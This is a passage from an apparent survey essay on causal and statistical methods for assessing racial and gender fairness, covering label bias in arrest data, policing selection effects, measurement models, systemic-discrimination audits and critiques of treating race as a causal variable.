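Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) also use the law-school data in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They predict first-year grades for Black and white students and adjust the predictions for fairness using an estimate of each student's hidden knowledge. They prove that, under their assumptions, counterfactually fair predictions must have the same distribution for both groups at each level of knowledge.

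The method sorts students into intervals of estimated knowledge. Within each interval, it finds each student's rank among students of the same race, then averages the predicted grades at that rank across the races. Two students with the same rank in the same interval therefore get the same prediction, whatever their race.

The researchers estimated knowledge in two main ways. One was the three-indicator model of Kusner and colleagues. The other was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a student's data into a single number and then tries to reconstruct the data from it. An appendix adds a version of the autoencoder with a penalty for any difference between the races in the distribution of that number. The table gives the results as percentages of those for a predictor with no fairness adjustment:

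| Estimator of knowledge | Prediction error | Unfairness at equal estimated knowledge | Overall gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-indicator model | 105.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder | 100.3% | 29.0% | 71.6% |
| Autoencoder with penalty | 102.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

(The measures of unfairness and the gap are squared distances between distributions of predictions. The main text has slightly different results for the autoencoder, with 20% of the unfairness and 77% of the gap remaining.)

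The gap in predicted grades almost vanished with one estimator and mostly remained with another, even though the adjustment method and the students were the same. Generali Lince and colleagues explain that the ordinary autoencoder's estimate of knowledge contains a lot of information about race. Matching students on that estimate partly matches them on race, so a comparison at "equal knowledge" misses much of the gap. With this estimator, the predictor's unfairness score was only 0.0005 even before any adjustment.

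The researchers treat this as a defect that the penalty corrects. They are right only if knowledge is independent of race, a disputable assumption that Kusner and colleagues also made. If it is not, the penalty removes a real difference. The unfairness score cannot be used to tell which is true, because it relies on the estimate of knowledge to define which students are alike.

The theory also assumes that a student's recorded data determine their knowledge exactly, but three noisy indicators can only narrow it down. The three-indicator version also uses the first-year average to estimate knowledge, and this is the grade the predictor is supposed to forecast. A law school choosing applicants would not have that grade yet, so the method might predict less accurately in use than in this test.

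Simulations in which the hidden variable's values are known suggest which errors do the most harm. Adding random noise to the estimate increased unfairness only slightly. When a biased recorded feature was mixed in instead, unfairness rose in proportion to the amount added, then levelled off, while the prediction error fell. An analyst who chose an estimator for its predictive accuracy could therefore choose the more biased one.

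## What do arrest records say about risk of crime?

An arrest depends on what a person does and on whether the police notice and act on it. Rearrest is therefore a debatable measure of reoffending, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges in its analysis of COMPAS data. Courts and prisons still commonly use tools that predict rearrest, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). The jail-time model likewise infers risk of crime partly from prior crimes and the COMPAS score.

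Label bias is systematic error in the outcome that a model learns to predict. If a model learns to predict arrests and a court treats its output as a prediction of crime, any uneven policing introduces error into the estimate of risk.

### When more information makes a prediction worse

Analysts often give an algorithm every variable they have, on the reasoning that useful ones will help and useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can fail under label bias. Their main example is a graph with five variables:

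| Variable | Recorded? | Arrows come into it from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood policing (N) | Yes | Nothing in the graph |
| Past behaviour (B₀) | No | Neighbourhood policing |
| Future behaviour (B₁) | No | Neighbourhood policing |
| Past arrests (A₀) | Yes | Past behaviour, neighbourhood policing |
| Future arrests (A₁) | Yes | Future behaviour, neighbourhood policing |

Past and future behaviour also share unrecorded causes, which is why a person's past helps to predict their future. The equations are linear:

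B₀ = βN + u₀ and B₁ = βN + u₁

A₀ = αN + γB₀ + e₀ and A₁ = αN + γB₁ + e₁

All five variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. β is the strength of the link between neighbourhood and behaviour, α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and δ is the covariance of u₀ and u₁.

Suppose that β is 0, so people behave the same way wherever they live, and that α, γ and δ are all 0.4, as in one of the paper's simulations. An analyst trains two models to predict future arrests, one from past arrests alone and the other from past arrests and neighbourhood. The equations imply these results:

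| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.22 | None | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.914 | 1.068 |

(The errors are root mean squares. Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of 1.)

Adding neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests but makes the prediction of behaviour worse than no prediction at all. This happens because past arrests are a collider, like the criminal record in the invented jail-time example. Of two people with the same record, the one who lives under heavier policing has probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend in future, although more likely to be arrested. The best prediction of behaviour from these two variables would give neighbourhood a weight of −0.08, whereas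 the model trained on arrests gives it +0.37.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for leaving a variable out. Compare people who are alike on all the other variables in the model. If, among them, the variable correlates with the proxy and with the true outcome in opposite directions, or does not correlate with the true outcome at all, dropping it improves the prediction of the true outcome. (The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that variable.) In the example, adding neighbourhood changes the mean squared error in predicting behaviour by

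c²V − 2cK

where c is the weight that the arrest model gives neighbourhood. V is the variance of N among people with the same past arrests, and K is its covariance with future behaviour among them. The product cV is the covariance of N with future arrests, so when c is positive, neighbourhood helps only if K is more than half of cV. With the other strengths at 0.4, β would have to exceed about 0.38.

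We cannot tell from arrest data whether β is that large. For example, if γ and δ stay at 0.4, a graph with β = 0.2 and α = 0.40 produces exactly the same correlations among neighbourhood, past arrests and future arrests as one with β = 0.4 and α = 0.32. But adding neighbourhood raises the mean squared error for behaviour by 0.08 in the first graph and lowers it by 0.05 in the second.

The paper's test on criminal justice data has the same limitation. It used 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simpler model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows which of these people reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, setting the log-odds of a new offence at

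−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (1 if the area is heavily policed)

The simpler model predicted simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the more complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Which model predicts better therefore depends on ρ, but the simulations don't show its actual value.

A healthcare example is stronger evidence because the data include something close to the true outcome. Hospitals use predicted medical spending to choose patients for extra care, but white patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients, who have less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model on 150 variables and another on 128 that excluded past spending and demographics. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients.

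Extra variables are not always harmful when the outcome is measured imperfectly. If arrests differed from behaviour only by random noise unrelated to any variable in the model, we would not expect extra variables to make predictions of behaviour worse.

### How often does an offence lead to an arrest?

Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as the least biased measure of offending, because police have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked this with FBI data on violent offences known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. The study included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

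| Offence | Incidents | Black offenders arrested | White offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

Police arrested white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders for every type of offence. Geography explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each of these areas, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide gap was 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

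Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations. The researchers also used a regression to try to isolate the effect of an offender's race on arrest, but the result depended on which incidents they included. White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference was weak or reversed when the victim was Black.

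These figures exclude crimes that never reached the police, and a national survey estimated that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Most Hispanic people count as white in the data, and the 16 states may not represent the rest of the country. Even so, the table shows that no single correction can convert arrest counts into offence counts. A tool that treats arrests for violence as a measure of violence would underestimate offending more for Black people than for white people in these data. It would also underestimate reoffending by rapists compared with people who commit aggravated assault, because rape leads to an arrest about half as often.

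For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence of the opposite bias, that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities. A count of prior crimes that combines all offences mixes the two biases.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the combined effect on four risk scores, three from the US and one from the UK. They calculated the scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, then compared Black and white people of similar age and the same sex. When they also matched people on arrests, Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of the scale's range. When they matched on estimated offences instead, the difference was 4.5 to 11.0 percent.

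To estimate offences, the researchers divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate for each type of crime and demographic group. If police make an arrest for one in ten offences, for example, 200 arrests imply 2,000 offences. The arrest rates came from two national surveys, one that asks people about their own drug use and drunk driving and one that asks victims about other crimes. The researchers then used a simulation to assign the offences that led to no arrest to people in the Texas data. They assumed that national arrest rates apply to one county and that people of all races answer the surveys equally honestly. The comparison still shows a weakness in the usual test of a risk tool, because a tool that gives similar scores to people with similar arrest records can give different scores to people who behave alike.

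### Comparisons among people the police stopped

Police records usually leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop. As the dispute over police shootings showed, being stopped is a collider, and a comparison restricted to stops can mislead. It can even reverse the direction of a bias, as in this invented example, in which officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people who behave alike:

| | Black people | White people |
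|---|---|---|
| Seen by police | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Threatening, all stopped | 100 | 100 |
| Not threatening, but stopped | 400 | 100 |
| Police use force on threatening people | 50 | 40 |
| Police use force on others | 20 | 4 |
| Force per stop | 14% | 22% |
| Force per person seen | 7.0% | 4.4% |

Officers stop harmless Black people more often than harmless white people. After a stop, they also use force more often on Black people, whether or not the person poses a threat. But the extra stops of harmless people lower the rate of force per stop for Black people, so an analyst with only the stop records would find a bias against white people.

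*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by multiplying two ratios. The first is the risk of force per stop for Black people divided by that for white people. The second is the ratio of Black to white people among those stopped, divided by the same ratio among everyone the police encounter. In the example, the first is 14/22, or 0.64, and the second is (500/200)/(1,000/1,000), or 2.5. Their product is 1.59, which matches the ratio of 7.0% to 4.4%.

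In New York City's stop-and-frisk records, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29. After correction it ranged from 13.6 to 32.3, depending on which survey the researchers used to estimate the racial mix of encounters.

The range understates the uncertainty in the corrected figures. No survey records everyone an officer sees, so Zhao and colleagues used the racial mix of residents or of people who reported contact with the police. If officers encountered Black residents three times as often as white residents, for instance because they patrolled Black neighbourhoods more, the estimate of 13.6, which uses the mix of residents, would fall to about 4.5. The calculation also does not adjust for what people were doing when officers saw them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this may inflate the estimate but think it very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

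The Broward County data cover only people the police had arrested. As with criminal records in the invented example, this restriction can link risk of crime to heavy policing even if the two are unrelated in the county as a whole. The jail-time graph has no variable for arrest, so it cannot represent this link between a person's risk and their disadvantage.

### Adding whether a crime occurred

A difference in police action may be justified if one person committed a crime and the other did not. *A Causal Framework To Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a hidden variable for whether the person in an incident committed a crime. Its graph also includes an earlier stage, in which somebody reports the incident, often by calling 911. Both the person's race and whether they committed a crime can affect whether someone reports them, whether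 police stop them and what police do next.

The key assumption is that race and crime are independent among people in the same context, such as the same neighbourhood and economic circumstances. This is weaker than assuming that racial groups have equal risk overall, because the groups may live in different contexts.

Under this assumption, if callers and police both treat the races equally, police should be equally likely to stop and act against reported people of either race within each context. A difference implies unequal treatment by callers, police or both, but finding none does not prove equal treatment, because bias by callers and bias by police can cancel out.

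To interpret a difference, write i for the share of reported people who are innocent, and p and q for the chances that police act against an innocent person and a guilty one. The overall chance of police action is then

ip + (1 − i)q

Suppose police act against 5% of the innocent people reported to them and 30% of the guilty ones, regardless of race. If 40% of reported white people and 70% of reported Black people are innocent, police act against 20% of the reported white people and 12.5% of the reported Black people. This gap arises because callers more often report innocent Black people, though it could be mistaken for police bias against white people.

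Where nearly everyone is innocent, as in airport security, a difference between groups must come mostly from how officers treat innocent people. When guilty and innocent people each make up a substantial share of those reported, analysts need further assumptions to locate the bias.

Han and colleagues applied the test to 911 calls and police stops in two cities. In New York between 2018 and 2020, most of the statistically significant differences between white people and Black or Hispanic people pointed to bias against the minority groups. In New Orleans between 2014 and 2020, most pointed to bias against white people. The researchers attribute the New York result to the police, and the New Orleans result to callers who over-report Black and Hispanic people.

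The second explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. Han and colleagues chose it because they consider police bias against white people unlikely. Both results also depend on how well the researchers measured context. They measured it by police precinct, and New Orleans has only eight police districts, each of which may contain very different neighbourhoods. Repeating the analysis with areas of 600 to 3,000 residents gave similar results, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

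### Treating the record as an imperfect measurement

Instead of choosing one proxy, an analyst can treat several recorded variables as imperfect measurements of the same hidden outcome. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, do this with the healthcare data. They assume that hidden health affects eight indicators, including medical costs, blood pressure and the number of chronic conditions. In simplified form, each indicator is

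Yⱼ = λⱼH + dⱼG + eⱼ

where H is health, G is 1 for one racial group and 0 for the other, and eⱼ is random error. The term dⱼ allows an indicator to be higher for one group at the same level of health. Researchers who study educational tests call this differential item functioning.

The basic version sets every dⱼ to zero, which assumes that errors have the same average in both groups. It also assumes that the indicators are independent once health is known, as in the three-indicator rule. When Boeschoten and colleagues first adjusted predicted costs for race, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk score. Predicting hidden health instead removed most of this difference, but part of that improvement was to be expected because the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight indicators that defined health.

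Allowing a group difference in the cost indicator improved the fit. At the same level of estimated health, costs were 22% higher for white patients (95% confidence interval: 19% to 25%). The researchers then applied the same procedure to the other indicators and found a difference in all eight, though some were very small. If they tested the indicators one at a time, as the description suggests, each estimate assumes that the other seven have no group difference, and these assumptions cannot all be true.

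At least one indicator has to be free of group bias, or the analyst has to know the size of its bias from elsewhere. If every indicator is biased in proportion to its λⱼ, the data look exactly as they would if the groups differed in H and there were no bias. For risk of crime, the obvious indicators are arrests, charges and convictions. All three start with the police, so heavier policing of one group would raise all three, and the model would estimate a higher risk of crime for that group. Because policing affects all three, they would also depend on one another even among people with the same risk.

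In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) applied a measurement model to the graph of neighbourhoods and arrests. They gave it prior distributions centred on the true values of β and γ, which they knew because the data were simulated. The model predicted behaviour better than two models trained on arrests, one that included neighbourhood and one that did not. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood policing, whereas the other two systematically overestimated or underestimated crime depending on where people lived.

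This success depended on the priors. Wrong values of either β or γ made predictions less accurate, and a wrong β also made the errors depend on neighbourhood again. For diabetes, Mikhaeil and colleagues could get the equivalent information from a health survey that tested people's blood sugar. An estimated 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Once the model included these rates, its predictions closely matched the actual frequency of diabetes in both groups. For crime, they consider β virtually impossible to measure. Surveys in which people report their own offences offer some evidence, but those answers may also contain errors that differ between groups.

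## Can systemic disadvantage be treated as one cause?

In the jail-time model, one hidden variable represents many social processes. Islam and colleagues name racism, sexism, poverty passed down through generations, the school-to-prison pipeline (school discipline that pushes children into the justice system) and the prison-industrial complex (the interests that profit from imprisonment). The model assigns each person either a low or a high level of combined impact from these processes.

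Treating systemic disadvantage as a single variable is harmless if the processes it combines affect every outcome in the same proportions, but otherwise it can hide a gap. Suppose poverty adds three months to a person's jail time, because poor defendants cannot pay bail, and heavy policing adds one month. In group A, 10% of people are poor and 30% live under heavy policing. In group B, 30% are poor and 10% live under heavy policing. Nobody in either group faces both. A model with one variable would count 40% of each group as disadvantaged and predict no gap, but disadvantage adds 0.6 months to group A's average jail time and 1.0 months to group B's.

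"Reducing disadvantage" also covers more than one intervention in this example. Ending cash bail would leave group A serving 0.2 months more than group B. Ending heavy policing would widen the original gap from 0.4 months to 0.6, because it mostly helps group A.

A two-level variable also fits poorly with the intersectional theory behind the model, because it can represent a Black woman as facing more disadvantage than a white woman, but not a different kind of disadvantage.

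### The missing arrow

The jail-time graph has arrows from disadvantage to age, charge degree and jail time, but not to the criminal record or the COMPAS score. This is odd, because Islam and colleagues justify the model by arguing that unfair social processes influence how risk is distributed. In the group's earlier paper, Foulds and colleagues drew a graph in which oppression affects every part of the system, including people's ability to reach their potential. They argued that chronic stress, bullying and poor healthcare leave some students with less mental capacity for study, and that oppression makes incarceration more likely.

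Infra-marginality is the principle that group differences in merit or risk should count when we judge bias. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports that critics of this principle think it neglects systemic barriers. A causal graph with no arrow from disadvantage to the record is open to the same objection.

There are at least two ways to add the arrow. Heavy policing could give disadvantaged people more convictions for the same conduct, as in the invented jail-time example. Or hardship could push some people into crime, which then leads to convictions. With Z for high risk and U for heavy disadvantage, as before, these two versions produce the same criminal records in each group:

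| | Through policing | Through offending |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high risk | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.5U |
| Probability of a record | 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.3U | 0.16 + 0.6Z |
| People with a record, A and B | 28% and 40% | 28% and 40% |
| People at high risk, A and B | 30% and 30% | 20% and 40% |
| Group B's high-risk share if its disadvantage fell to A's level | 30% | 20% |

Suppose a fairness constraint leads a model to estimate that 30% of each group is high-risk. These estimates are right in the policing version, but each is wrong by ten percentage points in the offending version. In that version, a city that used the estimates to allocate places on a crime-prevention course would give group B too few.

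Foulds and colleagues might reply that they are interested in potential, meaning the risk people would have had in a fair society. In the offending version, that risk is 10% for everyone. But a penalty on inequality doesn't push a model's estimates down to 10%, because equal estimates of 30% also avoid the penalty. To estimate potential, an analyst has to model how disadvantage affects risk, which requires the missing arrow.

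The omission also affects what the graph implies about policy. If a programme reduced disadvantage, everyone's criminal record would stay the same in the original graph. In both versions above, fewer people would acquire records, so the original graph would leave out any resulting reduction in jail time.

Adding the arrow would make age, charge degree and criminal record three indicators of disadvantage, which would be enough to identify a cause with two levels if nothing else linked the indicators. But age and criminal record are also linked because older people have had more time to acquire a record. The model could therefore label people "disadvantaged" partly because they are old.

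### Systemic discrimination as the result of other decisions

In *Systemic Discrimination*, the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) instead model a system as a set of decisions that affect one another. For example, a teacher's grades affect who gets into college, and a police officer's decision to arrest someone affects what a judge later reads. They define systemic discrimination as the part of a disparity in one decision that arises because people discriminated in other decisions.

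The researcher chooses which decision to study, which earlier or parallel decisions to include, and what counts as being equally qualified at the start. Consider white people (W) and Black people (B) with the same starting qualifications. Write m(g, h) for the average outcome when the decision-maker applies the standards used for group g to people with the attributes of group h, such as its work experience or criminal records. Then:

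- Total discrimination: m(W, W) − m(B, B)
- Direct discrimination: m(W, W) − m(B, W)
- Systemic discrimination: m(B, W) − m(B, B)

Direct and systemic discrimination add up to total discrimination. An equally valid version measures direct discrimination using Black people's attributes, as m(W, B) − m(B, B), and systemic discrimination using the standards for white people, as m(W, W) − m(W, B). The two versions give different answers when the decision-maker values an attribute differently in each group.

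The arithmetic is the same as for Nabi and Shpitser's direct and indirect effects, but here the indirect part includes only differences that arise within the chosen set of decisions. If a researcher includes only the final decision, total discrimination equals direct discrimination. If the researcher includes every decision and assumes that the groups start out the same, total discrimination equals the whole gap.

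The choice of what to hold equal between groups can reverse a finding. Bohren, Hull and Imas's 2024 draft of *Systemic Discrimination* gives an invented example in which a nurse records a patient's history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend cancer screening. Three economists study these recommendations, and each correctly answers a different question. The first gives Black and white patients identical files and finds that the doctor slightly favours Black patients. The second has patients report identical histories to the nurse and finds that white patients are slightly more likely to get a recommendation, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, because Black patients are less likely to know their family's medical history.

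Discrimination outside a decision can affect it in two ways. It can distort the information the decision relies on, as when a Black defendant is less likely to have a clean record than a white defendant who poses the same risk. A judge who knew the size of this distortion could correct for it. Discrimination can also change what people are able to do, as when discrimination in schools leaves someone with fewer skills. Adjusting how an employer reads a CV would not restore those skills.

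US law recognises some systemic discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas's 2022 working paper discusses *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for internal transfers. The rule applied to everybody, but it excluded many Black employees who could do the jobs, partly because of discrimination in schools. A study that compared employees with the same education would have found no discrimination.

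### An audit in two rounds

A conventional audit uses matched applications, like those in the "ban the box" experiment, to measure direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues propose an iterated audit, which measures direct discrimination at each decision and how the result of one decision affects the next.

In the first experiment in the 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms. They chose this industry because an earlier study had found especially large racial gaps in callbacks there, so the results may not be typical of other employers. Some applicants had no work experience and others had held one similar job:

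| Applicants | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An audit of experienced applicants would find only the four-point gap. But discrimination in the first round means that fewer Black applicants get experience. To estimate how many fewer, Bohren and colleagues counted local job openings and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. The median area had eight openings. The managers estimated that 55% of callbacks lead to an offer for inexperienced applicants and 71% for experienced ones.

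In a simplified calculation where every inexperienced applicant applies for all eight jobs and the decisions are independent, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get at least one offer. If they all take a job and then apply again, the average callback rate in the second round is 29.4% for white applicants and 19.4% for Black applicants, a gap of about 10 points rather than four.

How much of the callback gap is systemic depends on whether the analyst uses Black or white applicants' callback rates. Experience raises Black applicants' callback rate by 13.8 points and white applicants' by 5.4. The 25-point difference in experience therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the gap (35%) at Black applicants' rates and 1.4 points (14%) at white applicants' rates. Counting job offers instead of callbacks gives a higher range of 28% to 43%. Bohren and colleagues estimate about half for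 an area with the median number of openings. The evidence that first-round discrimination carries over is stronger than the evidence for any particular share.

The number of openings determines how much discrimination affects who gets experience. In the simplified calculation, the racial difference in experience is 7 points with one opening, 25 with eight and 1 with sixty. The difference is small with one opening because few people of either race find work, and small with sixty because nearly everyone does. Bohren and colleagues also find that systemic discrimination is greatest in markets of intermediate size, and suggest that policies against discrimination in entry-level hiring would do the most good there.

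### Letters of recommendation

The second experiment concerned gender and jobs in science and technology. Earlier studies had found that referees describe men and women differently, but real recommendation letters also differ because the candidates themselves differ. Bohren and colleagues therefore had a large language model write letters from identical CVs with male or female names. The letters differed in ways similar to those found earlier. For example, one man "independently spearheaded projects", while a woman "reliably developed and maintained" software.

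They then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates from three sets:

- **Set A:** a male name and a letter written for a man.
- **Set B:** a female name and a letter written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed.
- **Set C:** a female name and a letter written for a woman.

Comparing A with B measures direct discrimination, and comparing B with C measures the effect of the letters. The table gives the disadvantage to women as a percentage of a standard deviation. The direct figures are the differences between the other two rows.

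| | Likelihood of hiring | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total (A − C) | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Systemic (B − C) | 26.6% | 42.7% |
| Direct (A − B) | 2.0% | −11.3% |

Neither direct difference was statistically significant. Nearly all of the disadvantage came from the letters, and a conventional audit would have missed it. The gap hardly shrank after controlling for how much the letters described candidates in terms of ability, leadership, independence and outstanding quality, so it is unclear which features of the language mattered.

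This is good evidence that such differences in language can affect hiring managers, but it does not measure how much human referees' letters contribute to the gender gap in hiring. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that human letters differ. It found that women in the academic job market receive fewer letters that stress ability and more that stress hard work.

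Telling decision-makers about earlier discrimination may not be enough to correct for it. In an experiment from the working paper, Bohren and colleagues gave some fictitious Black applicants less work experience, to reflect the discrimination an earlier audit had measured. They told hiring managers about that audit and how it had shaped the CVs. The managers still rated these applicants about 20% of a standard deviation below white applicants, mostly because of the difference in experience.

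In another experiment, two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of their effort, but one of the companies underpaid members of one group. People who expected to be underpaid worked less hard, so discrimination by one company also created a pay gap at the other, which treated everybody equally.

This framework replaces a general disadvantage variable with particular decisions that researchers can study. If the outcome is jail time, these might be an officer's decision to arrest, a prosecutor's choice of charge and a judge's decision on bail. But the framework covers only disadvantage that comes from discrimination in the decisions the researcher chooses. Poverty that began with discrimination generations ago counts as a starting difference unless the researcher traces it back to that discrimination.

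### Is race separate from its effects?

All of these methods compare what happens to people of different races or genders when other things stay the same. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that some of those other things are part of what race and gender are.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize modularity, the assumption that we can change one arrow in a causal graph and leave the others as they were. Calculations of direct and indirect effects rely on this assumption. In one of their examples, a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Under modularity, we could send all Catholics to synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann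 call this relation constitutive rather than causal, like the relation between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that make it up.

They apply the argument to the Berkeley admissions data. The usual graph has an arrow from gender to choice of department. But they argue that society's association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. If equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, the categories "man" and "woman" would have changed. An estimate of how admissions staff would treat women in that world may therefore not help determine whether staff discriminate in ours.

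Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that these associations make discrimination a distinctive wrong. An employer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but would not be discriminating in the sense that concerns the law, because earlobes have no social meaning. The rejection would be discrimination if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. The "indirect effects" that an analyst removes would then be what makes the "direct effect" discriminatory.

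The earlobe example explains why some unequal treatment is especially wrong, but it does not show that the effect of that treatment cannot be measured. Changing the name on a CV changes the chance of a callback, whatever the moral explanation. The Catholic example is the stronger objection. If an intervention only changes the strength of other arrows, as "ban the box" laws seem to have done, a better graph can include that response. But adding arrows will not help if one box in the graph represents a category and another represents part of that category.

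Hu makes a related point in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020). Suppose US labour markets sort Black and white workers into different jobs with different pay. One analyst draws a worker's position in the labour market as a mediator between race and wages. Another treats the sorting as part of how race affects wages, and draws a single arrow from race to wages. They agree on all the causal facts, but the first reports a smaller direct effect. Anyone who equates discrimination with the direct effect will conclude that the first analyst found less discrimination. The choice between the graphs is partly a judgement about which differences employers should be held responsible for.

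### Replies to the objection

Supporters of causal graphs often point out that a cause need not be something an experimenter can change. The Moon causes tides, although nobody can move it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an intervention need not be practical, but they object that this one would turn the category into something else, just as a water molecule is no longer water once a hydrogen atom is removed.

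A more effective reply replaces race in the graph with somebody's perception of it. Researchers can vary the name on an application without changing society, and the effect on callbacks is well defined. Interpreting that effect still requires knowledge of society. As Hu notes, a gap in callbacks between applicants called Katie and Claire would not be evidence of prejudice against Claires, because they are not a social group. Researchers who give applicants identical CVs, but not identical hobbies, are also making a judgment about what employers may take into account. Hu agrees that a gap in such a study is evidence of discrimination, but denies that discrimination consists only of such gaps.

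Perception also covers only part of what people mean by the effect of race. It leaves out a neighbourhood's history, for example, except where that history affects how someone perceives a person now.

Specifying when the change happens also helps. In the car-industry experiment, changing the name on an application from a Black applicant who already has experience raises the callback rate by four points. In the simplified calculation, having the other name from the first round onwards makes a difference of about ten points. Both effects are well defined, but neither is *the* effect of race. Likewise, for jail time, changing how a judge perceives a defendant at a bail hearing differs from changing how police have perceived that person since childhood.

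A third option is to use race only to define the groups, and ask how the gap between them would change if a policy changed something else, such as access to a lawyer. This does not require imagining the same person with a different race, but it does assume that the rest of society would stay roughly the same. That assumption is more plausible for a legal-aid scheme in one county than for equalizing wealth across all racial groups. Hu doubts that race would affect police killings in the same way, or even mean the same thing, if all racial groups had equal wealth.

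### Which uses of the graph survive?

A graph is well justified when its arrows start from things a policy or an experiment can change. It can help predict how a bail fund would affect jail time, or help plan an audit of how judges respond to a defendant's perceived race. It can also make disagreements explicit. Hu's essay offers much of its criticism as advice to cautious users of causal graphs, who should defend their choice of boxes as a claim about society rather than present it as a purely statistical decision.

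Claims about the effect of race "alone" are much weaker, and this especially affects counterfactual fairness. The law-school example works only if a student of a different race would have had the same hidden knowledge, and someone who thinks schooling is part of what race means in the United States has no reason to accept that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would prefer diagrams that show which social facts make up a category, but they do not explain how to use them to estimate what a policy would do.

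The jail-time graph has no variable for race, so it is not meant to isolate race's effect. The disadvantage variable is the problem, because no programme moves a person from "high" to "low" on racism, sexism and poverty all at once. The graph could instead use separate variables for whether a defendant could afford bail, how heavily police patrolled the neighbourhood and how much time a lawyer spent on the case. These would cover less of what people mean by oppression, but officials could record and change each one, and researchers could then check whether the gap in jail time changed as the graph predicted.

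## How much hidden confounding would overturn a fairness finding?

Suppose that, among defendants with the same charge and criminal record, members of group B spend an average of 1.5 months longer in jail than members of group A. An analyst concludes that judges treat the groups differently. But some courts are slow and hold everybody longer before trial, and the data do not record which court handled each case. If a slow court adds m months to a person's jail time, and the share of defendants sent to slow courts is d higher in group B, slow courts account for m × d months of the difference.

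The analyst cannot estimate m or d from these data, but can work out which values would explain all 1.5 months:

| Months added by a slow court | Extra share of group B that would have to face one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50 percentage points |
| 5 | 30 percentage points |
| 10 | 15 percentage points |

This is a simple sensitivity analysis. The analyst assumes a strength for an unmeasured cause, recalculates the result, and tries stronger causes until the conclusion changes. Someone who knows the courts then judges whether a cause that strong is plausible. A recorded variable can serve as a benchmark. If a missed court date adds 2 months and is 10 percentage points more common in group B, it accounts for 0.2 months of the difference. Slow courts would have to account for 7.5 times as much to change the conclusion.

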